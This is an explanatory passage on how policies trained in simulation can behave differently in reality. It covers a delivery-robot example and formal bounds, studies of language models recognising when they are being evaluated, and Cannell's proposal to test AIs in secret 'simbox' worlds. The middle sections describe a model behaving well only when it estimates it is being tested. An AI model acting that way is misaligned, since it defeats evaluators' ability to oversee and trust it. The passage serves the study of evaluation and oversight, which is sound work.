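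The proof for Q-learning also assumes that the learner can see the full state. Suppose an operator diverts the delivery robot to the long route whenever he sees the worker, whom the robot cannot see. The robot's records would then be misleading in the same way as those of human drivers who avoid the worker. The robot would learn to prefer the short route and keep taking it after the operator left.

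### When observations reveal the environment

The policy that evolution strategies found is possible because the learner can tell the simulated task from the real one. Let h be everything a learner has observed so far, and suppose that no history from the simulator can also occur in reality. For any two policies α and β, define

π(a | h) = α(a | h) if h can occur in the simulator, and β(a | h) otherwise

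Then V_S(π) = V_S(α) and V_R(π) = V_R(β). Since α and β can be any policies, a simulated score alone places no limit on real behaviour. This difference can arise without any intention to deceive, because training only in the simulator never tests what the policy does after real histories. Its behaviour there depends on how it generalises.

A policy that acts only on the simulated state φ(s) has less opportunity to do this, because it must treat merged states alike. But if it has a memory, different dynamics can still reveal which environment it is in. The first time the delivery robot reaches the detour, it observes something that never happens in its original simulator.

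If some observations occur in both environments, simulated behaviour does limit real behaviour. Let P_S and P_R be the probabilities of what the learner observes before a particular decision, and consider how often it then makes a bad choice. The difference between its real and simulated rates can't exceed the total variation distance between P_S and P_R. If no observation is more than K times as likely in reality as in the simulator, then

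real rate ≤ K × simulated rate

Suppose the delivery robot has a camera, and the pavement is wet on 60% of real trips but never in the simulator. A policy could take the long route on dry pavement and the short route on wet pavement. It would never take the short route in the simulator, but it would take it on 60% of real trips and pass the worker on 9% of deliveries. If the designers made the pavement wet on 5% of simulated trips, K would be 12, and the robot would take the short route about 50 times in 1,000 simulated trips. Even rare simulated examples of real conditions can expose such a policy, if the designers know which conditions to include.

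Small differences also add up. If some visual detail appears in 50% of simulated images and 60% of real ones, the robot can correctly guess whether it is in simulation 55% of the time from one image and about 84% of the time from 100 independent images.

Designers can't simply train away a policy's ability to tell which environment it is in, because adaptation often depends on it. Chen and colleagues' guarantee for domain randomisation, for example, relies on a policy that uses its history to identify its environment. The memory that lets a policy adjust to a slippery street also lets it behave differently during a test.

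Researchers call a language model's ability to recognise a test "evaluation awareness". Needham and colleagues measured it in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to estimate the probability that each came from a test. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave a randomly chosen test transcript a higher estimate than a randomly chosen real one 83% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the human baseline was 92%.

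A score of 83% implies that a model could misbehave at least 42 percentage points more often in real use than in tests, by misbehaving only when its estimated probability of being tested fell below a certain cut-off. The experiment didn't test whether models do this, and newer models may be better at recognising tests.

### Raising an AI that doesn't know about simulations

One response is to test an AI that has no concept of a simulation. *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* (Cannell, 2022) calls such a test environment a "simbox". The AI would grow up among other agents in a world without modern technology or human books. Magic would replace technology, so researchers could see how the AI handles dangerous powers without giving it the idea of a computer. Human judges would score its behaviour without its ever knowing about them. In one proposed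 final test, the most successful AI chooses between permanent power over its world and giving up its own life to resurrect and empower the other agents.

Cannell wants to keep the test secret mainly because an AI that knew about it might behave well only to pass. Belief in divine judgement after death could have the same effect, so he wants worlds whose religions don't reward altruism. He argues that even a powerful mind is limited by what it has been able to learn. A genius raised in a village around 400 BC might at best have become a Pythagoras or a Plato, and would have been very unlikely to work out that the world was a computer program.

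Critics reply that an advanced AI could easily guess that one computation is running inside another. Defenders answer that the AI would lack even the simpler concepts needed to form that idea. Another critic objects that safety shouldn't depend on a potentially superintelligent AI never discovering a fact.

*LOVE in a simbox* (2022), a sympathetic review of the proposal, finds realism a bigger problem than escape. A small village might be enough to reveal many kinds of psychopathy, but showing how an AI treats outsiders would take a larger society and more computing power. A world with few resources might also make the AI less ambitious than it would be in ours. If the world appeared to have vast resources, the AI might try to build planet-sized computers, which the simulation couldn't support. The reviewer expects that researchers would then have to shut the simulation down. The reviewer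 also worries that the training could produce an AI that partly wants to look altruistic, in which case good behaviour in the simbox would be weak evidence about its motives.

A simbox hides from the AI that it is being tested, but the simulated world still looks different from the real one. A world of villages and magic produces observations that an AI would never have in a modern city, so the bounds above give no useful limit on how the AI would behave in that city. Cannell intends simboxes mainly for evaluating AI designs, and would train a final version for the real world. The results would therefore show whether a design tends to produce altruistic agents in several different worlds, and researchers would have to assume that this tendency carries over to ours.

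Cannell also advises against putting an AI in a simbox if it has already learned from much of the internet, because it could be hard to contain and its awareness could spoil the test. This excludes today's leading language models, which learn from large amounts of internet text.
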